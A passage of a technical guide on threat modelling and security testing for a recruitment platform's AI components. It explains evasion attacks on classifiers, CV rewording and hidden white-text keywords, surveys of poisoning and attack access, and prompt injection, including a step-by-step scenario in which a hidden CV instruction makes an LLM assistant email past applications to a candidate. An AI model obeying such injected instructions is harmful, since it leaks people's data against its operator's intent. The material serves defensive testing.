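Most of the questions, however, are about ordinary facts, which the owner of each component can answer without knowing about attack methods. For example, the recruitment company knows that it trains A itself, that it rents an LLM and that B can send email. OWASP also offers an AI adviser that interviews users about their system. This may help beginners, but the company would still need to check the adviser's conclusions.

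The objection is stronger for harm, motive and access, because many companies have few people who can judge these for an AI system. Raff and colleagues cite an earlier study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models hard for attackers to mislead. A company with few such people might do better to start with a short list of threats, then use the questions to look for omissions. It should also treat "we don't know" as a yes until someone finds out.

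### Three hard cases

The questions are most useful for components that do not fit the usual picture of predictive or generative AI.

#### An LLM that classifies

The questions show that both indirect prompt injection and evasion apply to component C, so the company needs to test it with injected instructions and with misleading data. OWASP's example of untrusted data in a prompt is a résumé.

The answer to the question about text output depends on a few lines of ordinary code. An LLM can produce any text, including a malicious script, but the platform accepts only "meets" or "does not meet" from C. If the software rejects everything else, C cannot pass a script to another program. The company should check those lines with a conventional software test.

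#### A predictive model from a supplier

Suppose the company replaced A with a ranking model that a supplier trains and runs. The new model would still be predictive, and candidates would still have a reason to evade it. Several answers to OWASP's questions would change, even though a list of threats by AI type would stay the same.

Poisoning would become a supply-chain threat, and the company would need evidence from the supplier about the training data. The supplier would be responsible for preventing changes to the running model. Extraction would no longer threaten the company's own intellectual property, though a candidate could still use a stolen copy to prepare an evasion attack. Leaks of input data would matter more because the supplier's systems would have to read candidates' details.

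If the supplier fine-tuned the model on the company's own interview outcomes, the company would again have to consider poisoning of its own data. OWASP describes fine-tuning a hosted model as a shared responsibility. The company and the supplier would need to agree on who checks the interview records and who tests the fine-tuned model.

#### A model that receives its examples at the time of use

A tabular foundation model is a general-purpose model for data in rows and columns that its developer has trained on many tables. A company gives the model labelled examples and a new row, and the model predicts the missing label without further training. For example, the recruitment company could supply 1,000 past applications with their interview outcomes, followed by a new application.

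The model would be predictive, because it returns a class or a score. It would read numbers and categories rather than instructions, so ordinary prompt injection would not apply. But the system would add data to the model's input for every prediction. OWASP wrote its question about added data with document retrieval, agent memory and system prompts in mind, but it also applies here.

An attacker who could change the 1,000 past applications could change the next prediction, whereas with the present version of A they would have to wait for the quarterly retraining. The applications would also be sensitive, and under OWASP's advice the company should treat them like training data. It would therefore have to consider whether someone could use the model's outputs to find out whose applications were among the examples.

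Testing would be easier in some ways, because the company could add false records to a copy of the examples and compare the predictions immediately, without retraining anything. It would also have to test the database that supplies the examples, as it does for B's document store. If the company used a list of threats for predictive AI, it might look only at the supplier's original training data and miss the records that it sends with each request.

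### How often organisations meet these attacks

Motive and access make an attack plausible, but they do not show how common it is. This matters because protection has a cost. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let a be the accuracy of the ordinary model, q the share of inputs that are attacks and d the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on other inputs. The two error rates are:

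ordinary model: (1 − q)(1 − a) + q = 1 − a + aq

robust model: 1 − a + d

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when d is less than aq. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Including the extra cost of training would lower this limit. The limit should be higher if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it may.

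The calculation depends heavily on q, but there is little reliable evidence about its size. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* that nobody had yet proposed a system for collecting reports of AI security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) assembled a database of 32 incidents from earlier reports and their own research. Many of these resulted from failures to follow established security and privacy practice. The known cases can show how attacks happen, but not what share of systems suffer them.

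#### Which systems outsiders can reach

The evidence about access is better. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about who could see or change the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. It compared their answers with the access that published attacks require.

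| Attack | Access that an outsider needs | Respondents whose systems gave this access |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | Submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Evasion without access to the model | Submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor poisoning | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
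| Evasion with access to the model | See the model and submit inputs | 4.1% |

Grosse and colleagues found that about a quarter of their survey respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, model or outputs. They conclude that all the attacks they studied are possible in practice, but that not every threat applies to every system. These findings support OWASP's advice to check access before deciding what to test.

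The figure for poisoning may be too low, because an attacker can sometimes change data before a company collects it. Some respondents kept their training data private but had taken much of it from public sources. Nearly half also fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor.

The survey also suggests that many published attacks assume an unusual amount of access. Of 11 evasion attacks the researchers compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit.

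A candidate on the recruitment platform has even less access. They can submit a CV and learn whether they are invited to interview, but they never see the score from A. About 7% of respondents described systems in which outsiders could submit inputs without seeing any outputs. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attacks under these conditions, where an attacker has to develop the input on another model and hope it also works on the target.

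These figures describe opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Respondents reported on their own systems, mostly in Europe and North America, between April and July 2023. The researchers excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is more useful for component A than for B and C. A is also fairly typical of the surveyed models, since 27% of respondents worked with between 10 and 100 features.

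#### What attackers have done

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of a model's input would affect the output. Many published evasion attacks calculate or estimate gradients to find the most effective change.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples. According to their 2023 slides, they then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

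This is good evidence that simple tricks can still cause problems for a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones, because the sample contained only pages about which the model was uncertain. It would have missed any attack that made the model confidently accept a phishing page. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

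The same slides describe a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries, and the team in third place needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of effort.

Later work gives little reason to change this picture of evasion. Raff and colleagues searched MITRE's ATLAS and well-known papers for real-world cases and chose eight that had enough detail and did not rely on human effort alone. In several of these, researchers had carried out the attack with no malicious purpose. The search found no example of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim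 from Apruzzese's work that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid network intrusion detection, but adds no independent evidence.

For component A, the company should at least try what an ordinary candidate would try, such as copying phrases from the job advertisement or exaggerating years of experience. These attacks need no knowledge of the model. The evidence is much less useful for assessing prompt injection, because most of it concerns predictive models. The company should not conclude that attacks on B and C are rare just because these studies contain few of them.

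### Threats to the recruitment platform

The table below applies OWASP's questions, and then the check on harm, motive and access, to the three components. It combines some of NIST's 23 numbered attacks and adds threats from OWASP. "Yes" means the company should test for the threat, or ask the supplier for evidence if only the supplier can test for it.

| Threat | A: ranks candidates | B: summarises, answers and sends email | C: checks minimum requirements |
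|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | No: A reads only numbers | Yes: a recruiter could type instructions to get restricted records | No: C receives CVs, not typed requests |
| Indirect prompt injection | No: A cannot follow instructions | Yes: CVs and past applications enter the prompt | Yes: the candidate's CV enters the prompt |
| Evasion | Yes: a candidate gains from a higher rank and writes the CV | No: B's task is to summarise and answer, not to classify | Yes: a candidate gains from "meets" and writes the CV |
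| Poisoning of the company's training data | Yes: applications and interview outcomes feed the quarterly retraining | No: the company does not train the LLM | No: the company does not train the LLM |
| Poisoning of a supplier's model | No: the company trains A itself | Yes: the supplier trains the LLM, so the company needs evidence | Yes: C uses the same LLM as B |
| Changes to the running model | Yes: an insider could alter one of the 41 parameters | Yes: the supplier has to prevent this and provide evidence | Yes: the same evidence covers C |
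| Manipulation of data added to the input | No: the platform sends A only the candidate's 40 features | Yes: strangers' applications enter the document store | Yes: someone could edit C's standing instructions |
| Leaks of training or retrieval data through outputs | Yes: an insider could use A's scores to find out who applied before | Yes: B could reveal a past application | No: C looks up no records and returns only two labels |
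| Model extraction | Yes: a copy of A would help someone prepare an evasion attack | No: the supplier protects its own LLM | No: the supplier protects its own LLM |
| Leaks of input data | Yes: the features describe real people, though they stay in-house | Yes: CVs and retrieved records go to the supplier | Yes: CVs go to the supplier |
| Output that attacks other software | No: A returns a number | Yes: browsers and email programs display B's text | No: the platform accepts only two labels |
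| Unauthorised use of tools | No: A has no tools | Yes: B can send email | No: C has no tools |
| Resource exhaustion | No: each score takes almost no computing power | Yes: long documents and answers cost money and time | Yes: a flood of applications would lead to many paid LLM requests |

Some of these decisions were close, including whether to list extraction for A. A's parameters have little commercial value, because anyone with similar data could train their own logistic regression. Extraction stays on the list only because a candidate could use a copy to test CVs in private. Candidates never see A's scores, so the attacker is probably a recruiter or another employee who does, perhaps acting for a friend.

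Poisoning also applies to A, although most people have little motive to attempt it. A single candidate gains almost nothing from influencing the next quarter's model. A recruitment agency that submits hundreds of candidates could gain more, especially if A learned to favour something the agency's CVs have in common. The agency would not control the interview results, which makes the attack harder, but it would control many applications.

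The "no" for evasion of B is the least certain answer in the table. B's official task involves no classification, but nothing prevents a recruiter from asking it whether a candidate is suitable. B would then be making the same kind of judgement as C, and a candidate would have the same reason to mislead it. The company should check what recruiters ask B before leaving this test out.

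## Evasion: misleading a model with data

The recruitment company has decided to test components A and C for evasion. The tester has to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that mislead a model through their data rather than through instructions.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a model f and an input x whose correct label is y, and suppose that the model classifies x correctly, so f(x) = y. An attacker then adds a change d. The result is an adversarial example if

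f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ e

where e is the largest change that the tester allows. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of d. Three norms are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one feature.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one.
- L0 is the number of features that changed.

Testers of image classifiers often use L∞ with e = 8/255. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

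The definition assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. This is safe for a photograph of a cat if nobody can see the difference. It is less safe for a CV, because a candidate who takes a course and adds it to the CV may deserve a higher score. The company can avoid this problem by starting with the CV of a past applicant who did badly at interview. If a tester rewrites that CV without adding any real qualification, a high score from component A is still wrong.

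Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers attacked linear classifiers used as spam filters. Component A is also essentially a linear model, so its simplicity does not protect it.

### Four ways to search

#### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who knows the model's parameters can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the model's error.

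1. Start from an input that the model classifies correctly.
2. Calculate the gradient of the error for every feature.
3. Move each feature by a small step s in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a feature is now more than e away from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

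With the L∞ norm, one round is

x ← P(x + s · sign(g))

where g is the gradient, sign(g) keeps only its direction for each feature, and P is the projection. The name refers to "descent" because an attacker can also write the goal as a quantity to minimise.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, uses steps of 2/255, a limit of 8/255 and 100 rounds. Four steps in one direction would reach the limit, so PGD uses the remaining rounds to search for a better combination of changes within it. PGD can still miss an adversarial example, so a failed search does not prove that none exists.

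#### Query-only search

An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient that PGD calculates. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change one feature slightly, measure how much the score changes, and repeat this for the other features.

An attacker can still search for a misleading input if the model returns only a label. The Boundary Attack moves at random along the boundary between two labels and rejects steps that do not help. HopSkipJumpAttack improves on it by estimating the gradient, so it needs fewer queries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-only methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

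Companies can slow this search by limiting queries. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends a limit per user and an overall limit in case attackers spread their queries over several accounts. A recruiter could run such a search on component A, but a job candidate could hardly do so, because candidates never see the scores.

#### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate model and submits the resulting inputs to the target. This often works because models for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

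The attacker may be able to prepare the attack without querying the target. For example, a recruitment agency that knows which of its own candidates got interviews could train a rough copy of component A from those results.

#### Heuristic changes

An attacker can also use knowledge of the task to guess which inputs will mislead the model. OWASP suggests replacing words with synonyms, adding typos, and rotating or rescaling images. One of its examples is checking whether a classifier mistakes a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign.

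### Feasible changes

A search can produce inputs that no attacker could use. OWASP therefore tells testers to set feasibility criteria before they begin. A feasible input must get past any checks, such as anomaly detection or human review, and an attacker must be able to create it in practice. If a system takes its images directly from a low-resolution camera, for example, an attacker has little chance of making precise changes to individual pixels.

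A norm works fairly well for images because all colour values share a scale, and a small change to each of them is hard to see. It works less well for CVs and card payments. A limit of 1 on every feature of a CV might allow an extra year of experience, which is easy to claim, and a university degree, which a recruiter can check. A payer can choose the amount and time of a payment but cannot change the age of the account. Some features also depend on others, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts.

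Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network security in which attacks designed for images produced infeasible inputs. Newer methods for tabular data are designed to produce feasible ones. *CaFA* (2025) looks for attacks that satisfy a database's constraints and take the attacker little effort. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) added a quick step to the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack to make their results fit the logic of the data. The constrained HopSkipJumpAttack found around four times as many adversarial examples as the constrained Boundary Attack, but they were further from the original records. A tester who wants inconspicuous changes might therefore prefer the constrained Boundary Attack.

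PGD changes the 40 numbers that component A reads, but a candidate can change only the CV itself. The tester therefore has to write a CV from which the parser extracts the altered numbers.

### OWASP's test procedure

OWASP's evasion test covers whether the model gives harmful wrong answers, whether the system can slow or stop the search for them, and whether an attacker could prepare the attack on a surrogate model. The tester sets the feasibility criteria, then tries the perfect-knowledge, query-only, transfer and heuristic searches in that order. The tester can skip the remaining searches once one finds a feasible input that would cause unacceptable harm.

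The tester continues each search for as long as the relevant attacker could and would. If the tester is unsure whether an input is feasible, they check separately, for example by seeing whether the existing detection system blocks it.

OWASP illustrates the procedure with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the perfect-knowledge search because an attacker is very unlikely to steal the model. The query-only search finds some adversarial examples, but most are infeasible and the feasible ones do no harm. The tester then looks for a surrogate. No suitable model exists, but there is a database of horse photographs with ages, and the likely attackers include a machine-learning expert with several days to spare. The tester therefore trains a surrogate on the database and runs PGD on it. Several of the resulting images fool the surrogate, and some of these also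 fool the real model. One of them would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

The result depends on the assumed attacker as well as the model. If the only plausible attacker had been a horse dealer with one free evening and no technical knowledge, the tester would have had no reason to train a surrogate, and the same system might have passed. The company should agree on the attacker's skills and time before the test, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to get a better result.

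If the system fails a test, OWASP requires the company to add protection and repeat the test until the system passes. OWASP also recommends testing ordinary inputs, because a new detection system might block honest users.

### A worked case on component A

Component A ranks candidates but does not accept or reject them, so the tester needs a cut-off to define a wrong result. Suppose recruiters normally read only the CVs with p above 0.5, which corresponds to a logit z above 0.

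The tester chooses a past applicant who did badly at interview and whose application has a logit of −0.40, or p of about 0.40. The model correctly places this person below the cut-off. The tester then looks for changes that the applicant could have made to the CV.

| Feature | Weight | Change to the CV | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of relevant experience | 0.20 per year | Describe a year of unrelated work as relevant | +0.20 |
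| Advertised skills named in the CV | 0.15 per skill | Copy the one missing skill from the advertisement | +0.15 |
| Number of projects | 0.10 per project | Split one long project into two | +0.10 |

The CV itself limits each change to one unit. It contains only one year of work that the applicant could plausibly redescribe, it already names all the other advertised skills, and only one project is long enough to split. With all three changes, the logit is

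z = −0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.05

and p rises to about 0.51. The applicant needs all three, because the best two would raise z only to −0.05.

PGD gives the same answer because the gradient of z in a linear model is the vector of weights, so the best direction never changes. If the tester restricts PGD to these three features, with a step of 0.25 and a limit of 1, z goes from −0.40 to −0.2875, −0.175, −0.0625 and finally 0.05. Only the last result describes a possible CV, because a CV either names a skill or does not.

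Without the restriction, PGD would move all 40 features by up to 1. The logit would probably rise much further, but part of the rise would come from changes that no candidate could make, so the test report would overstate the danger.

The tester uploads the rewritten CV to a test copy of the platform, in case the parser reads it differently, and records:

- the application used, its known outcome and the version of component A
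- the logit before and after, and the cut-off
- each change and the reason it is feasible
- the type of search and the knowledge it required, which here means the weights
- whether a recruiter who read the new CV noticed anything odd
- the likely harm and the conclusion

The company may be able to accept the harm of one weak candidate scoring just above the cut-off. OWASP notes that a single evasion input is sometimes enough to cause unacceptable harm, while other cases require a series of them. The tester should therefore try similar changes on more past applications. If the same three edits help many weak candidates, a website with advice for job seekers could make those edits common.

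The tester summarises the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them within a stated limit. Suppose A classifies 160 of 200 past applications correctly, and feasible changes lift 30 of the correctly rejected applicants above the cut-off. Its ordinary accuracy is 80% (160/200), and its robust accuracy is 65% (130/200). The tester need not attack the successful applicants, because no candidate wants a lower score.

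### How well current classifiers resist evasion

Robustness figures are most comparable for image classifiers. A standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. On this benchmark, *VanillaBench* (2026) tested models designed to resist attack, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes versions of PGD. Their robust accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%, compared with 82–94% accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy was similar, at 26% to 64%, even though the limit was only 4/255.

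*Auto-ART* includes a better result for CIFAR-10. Its ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard range from 43.21% to 70.69% accuracy under attack. It describes the highest figure, from a 2023 model, as the state of the art, though newer models may have overtaken it. A specially hardened classifier with this score still gets about three in ten images wrong when an attacker can make changes that are hard to see.

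A reported robust accuracy can also be too high, since a stronger attack might find examples that the tester missed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. *VanillaBench* found that this training substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered images, even when the compared models had the same architecture.

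These percentages don't show how component A would perform, because a limit of 8/255 has no meaning for a CV. Work on tabular data is closer to A. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that most of the tabular models it tested resisted evasion poorly, although the results varied with the dataset. The foundation models were generally not robust either, so the company could not rely on replacing A with one of them to solve the problem.

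*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested a text attack on Jev, a commercial model that reads about a case and returns only a probability, an option or a score. The attack adds up to ten short comments, each labelled as external. The comments may reinterpret the facts but may not add any or tell Jev what to answer. In one example, two comments presented a sarcastic remark in a review as praise, and Jev changed its rating from negative to neutral.

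One language model wrote the comments, and a second rejected any that broke the rules. The attack then built on the comments that moved Jev's output furthest towards a wrong answer, using up to 100 queries per case. At the start of the attack, Jev answered 216 of the 300 test cases correctly. The comments changed 75 of those answers (34.7%) by a clear margin, and each success took 14.3 queries on average. Jev's robust accuracy fell from 72% to 47%. Repeating the query without any comments changed only 1.4% of the correct answers, so chance explains little of the effect. Five other models did worse, and 47–67% of their correct answers changed.

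Wang and colleagues also show that counting changed answers can overstate an attack's success, because some of the new answers may be correct. An earlier attack, JevOut, changed more of Jev's answers than the new attack did, 125 out of 221. But an independent check found new facts in 99 of those 125 cases, which can make the new answer correct. The same check approved 65 of the new attack's 75 successes.

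Their defence repeats the query without the comments from outsiders and uses the new answer. It blocked every attack they replayed. Component C cannot use it because the candidate wrote the whole CV, so removing outsiders' text would leave C nothing to assess.

### Rewording a CV for component C

Like Jev, C reads text and returns a label. However, a candidate can describe the same career in different words instead of adding comments.

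*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect of such rewording. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five versions: the original with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of disorder that software can introduce when it extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the qualifications. Six LLMs then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared how pairs of candidates ranked before and after the rewording.

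The order changed in 28.5–45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The LLM that was best at recognising the stronger candidate still changed its order in 29.6%. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed theirs in only 4.0% and 5.2%, partly because the rewritten CVs kept many of the keywords.

These percentages are not attack success rates, because some pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates and a changed order could also correct an earlier mistake. The LLMs were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the one behind B and C may change its rankings less often. However, nobody was searching for the most effective wording, as a dishonest candidate would.

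Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, searched for the wording that LLM reviewers of scientific papers would score highest. An attacking LLM paraphrased a paper's abstract over 32 rounds, using the scores of earlier versions to write better ones. A filter rejected paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning. For papers judged by the rules of the NeurIPS conference, the average score rose from 2.3 to as much as 4.8 out of 6. The same number of paraphrases generated without feedback raised it to only 2.5, so most of the gain came from the search.

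The method is a query-only attack, and its results transferred to LLMs not used in the search. Across the conferences, papers that started with an average score of 2.7 received 3.2–3.8 from those LLMs. A candidate could therefore practise on another LLM, but Kaneko's search used roughly 2,000 reviews per paper, and a job application may not justify the expense.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested CV screening with 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. One of their attacks hid keywords from the advertisement in the profile, for example as white text on a white background. The keywords did more than reword the profile, because they added claims about skills, but they gave the LLM no instructions. The attack raised the LLM's rating in 6.6–22.5% of cases in ten of the twelve model settings, and in 82.4% and 93.7% of cases in the other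 two.

The highest figure came from GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning. With high reasoning, the same model raised its rating in only 9.1% of cases. The company should therefore test C with the exact settings it uses, and retest if someone lowers the reasoning level to save money. Some of the lower percentages may be ordinary variation, since the LLMs ran at their default randomness settings.

### Reusing the test on both components

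The company can take some parts of the test for A and use them on C with little change.

| Part of the test | Component A | Component C | Can the company reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lift an unsuitable candidate above the cut-off | Turn "does not meet" into "meets" | Yes |
| Feasibility rule | A candidate could make the change, and a recruiter would not notice | The same | Yes |
| Labelled cases | Past CVs with interview outcomes | The same CVs, with a human decision on the minimum requirements | Yes, after adding the second label |
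| Search | PGD with the 41 parameters | Queries, transfer from another LLM, heuristic changes | No |
| Numerical limit | One unit for each of three features | A limit on changes in meaning | No |

The goal and the feasibility rule are the same for both components because they come from the candidate's situation. The tester can upload one rewritten CV and record both results. But the company should also give C some CVs that the test of A would never produce, because new wording that leaves all 40 features unchanged can't change A's score but may change C's answer.

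The interview outcome is not the correct label for C, because an applicant can meet the minimum requirements and still do badly at interview. People may also disagree about the requirements. When Mu and colleagues asked three experienced people to rate 61 pairs of jobs and candidates as a strong, potential or poor match, all three agreed on only 20. Definite requirements, such as a driving licence, should cause less disagreement. The company could begin with CVs that every reviewer rejects, because a "meets" result for one of these is hard to defend.

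The company cannot use PGD on C because it cannot calculate a gradient without the LLM's parameters. It could try a transfer attack, calculating gradients on an LLM with public parameters and testing the resulting CVs on C, but a failure would be weaker evidence of C's robustness than a failed PGD search is of A's. Like any LLM, C also needs repeated trials.

The numerical limits on A's features have no equivalent in text, because replacing "led" with "helped" makes a very different claim, while a complete rewrite can keep every fact. Kaneko used an automatic similarity score with a minimum of 0.85, then asked three people to check a sample of the paraphrases. The company could do the same for C, but it would have to use real CVs to choose its own minimum, and a person would still need to read any version that changed the verdict.

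## Prompt injection: misleading a model with instructions

A candidate who rewords a CV misleads component C with data. The same candidate could instead add a sentence that tells C which answer to return. This is prompt injection, which means giving a generative model instructions that make it act against its operator's intent. Prompt injection also threatens B.

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives instructions and content in one stream. When C checks a CV, the platform sends the LLM the company's instructions and the text of the CV as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Developers can put a marker between the two parts, but the marker is only more text. The LLM predicts each new token from the whole sequence, and nothing in this process stops a sentence in the CV from having the same effect as a sentence from the company.

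Developers train LLMs to prioritise the operator's instructions, and this often works. But the training only makes the right behaviour more likely. No other software enforces that behaviour, so an unusual CV may still bypass the training.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions. A recruiter might tell B to disregard the company's access rules and show a restricted application. Only people with a login can do this, so the company at least knows who they are.

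In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the system will read. NIST also calls this "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent that processes emails, websites or other outside data. The attacker needs no login and is usually not the person using the model when the attack takes effect. On the recruitment platform, a candidate would write the instruction, and a recruiter would unknowingly trigger it by asking for a summary.

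*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) defines jailbreaking as manipulating an LLM to get past its built-in safety mechanisms and produce restricted output. "Jailbreaking" describes the attacker's goal, while "direct" and "indirect" describe the route, so one attack can be both direct injection and jailbreaking. A recruiter jailbreaks B by tricking it into writing threatening emails that the LLM's developer trained it to refuse. Getting B to show a restricted application is not necessarily a jailbreak, because the developer made no rule about this company's records.

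The difference matters when the company reads other people's test results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI security company Gray Swan publishes test results for leading models, has separate benchmarks for jailbreaks and indirect injection. A single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That figure is little help in predicting whether the same model would obey an instruction in a CV to send an email, since sending email can be a normal task.

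### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and suggests a comparison with SQL injection, one that NIST's taxonomy also makes. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

He accepts that the two attacks look alike. In both, the system treats data as a command. In one of his examples, a recruitment system asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

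Parameterised queries prevent injection attacks on databases. The developer writes the command in advance, leaves gaps for the user's data, and sends the data separately, so the database never interprets that data as a command. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, describes a similar solution for buffer overflows, in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory and may run as code. Memory-safe programming languages remove the cause. Using antivirus software to look for known malicious code in the input is less effective.

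LLMs have no counterpart to the parameterised query. David C lists several approaches researchers are trying, including detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking which text is data. All of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make, so they seem closer to the antivirus software than to the memory-safe language. He concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

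He suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks an LLM will always be confusable to some extent. The company should therefore limit what the LLM can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the LLM's judgement. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for it.

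To check for SQL injection, a tester can read the platform's code and confirm that every database query uses parameters. No similar inspection can show that component B is safe from prompt injection, so the tester has to estimate how often attacks succeed and find out how much harm a successful one could do.

### Three conditions for data theft

An indirect injection can steal data if a system meets three conditions:

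1. It reads untrusted content.
2. It has access to sensitive data.
3. It has a way to send data out.

OWASP's advice on testing retrieval systems uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted content, access to sensitive data and an outgoing channel. In an attack, the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, and the sensitive data leaves through the outgoing channel.

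Component B meets all three conditions, and an attack on it could go as follows:

1. A candidate uploads a CV that contains an instruction in white text on a white background.
2. The parser extracts all the text, including the white text, and writes it to the database.
3. A recruiter asks B how the candidate compares with earlier applicants, so the platform puts the CV and several past applications into the same prompt.
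4. The LLM follows the hidden instruction and emails the past applications to the candidate.

The recruiter might still receive a sensible comparison and notice nothing. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak, which allowed data theft without any action by the user.

Removing any one of the conditions would prevent the theft, but B cannot do its job without reading CVs. The company could keep past applications out of any prompt that contains a new CV, though recruiters would then lose the comparison between them. Restricting email is probably easier, for example by allowing B to write only to company addresses. A list of approved recipients would also help, but not if it included all applicants, because the attacker is an applicant.

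David C recommends a broader rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A candidate has no right to read other applications or send email from the company's account, so B would lose both permissions while it read a CV. Applied strictly, the rule would also cover past applications, since strangers wrote those too, so B could hardly ever send email.

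As a compromise, B could draft emails and a recruiter could send them, but this works only if recruiters read the drafts. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or a long series of approval requests can lead the reviewer to approve a harmful action.

The company also has to check for less obvious ways that data could leave the system. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* covers data theft through an agent's web search tool. B has no such tool, but its answers appear in recruiters' browsers. If an answer includes an image with an outside web address, the browser may contact that address automatically, and the address can contain stolen text.

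### Designing an injection test

OWASP's procedure for testing for prompt injection begins with a base set of attack inputs from a public repository or a testing tool. The set should cover different strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding the text. The tester leaves out attacks whose success the company would accept, but saves them in case the company's view of the risk changes.

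Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times over. He reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. That finding concerns training, but the warning also applies to testing, so the company should count the strategies it has tried as well as the inputs.

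#### Tailoring and detection

Next, the tester adapts the attacks to the system. Standard attack sets are often designed to elicit offensive or dangerous text, which is a minor concern for a recruitment platform. The worst outcomes here involve other people's data, email and hiring decisions.

OWASP advises pairing each attack with a detection method, so that software can recognise most successes automatically. For the recruitment platform, the pairs might look like this:

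| Goal of the attack | Where the tester puts the instruction | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Make B email a past application to an outsider | In an uploaded CV | The test mail server receives the application's reference number |
| Make B show a restricted application | In a recruiter's typed request | The application's reference number appears in the answer |
| Make B describe a weak candidate as strong | In an uploaded CV | A person or a second LLM finds praise that the CV does not support |
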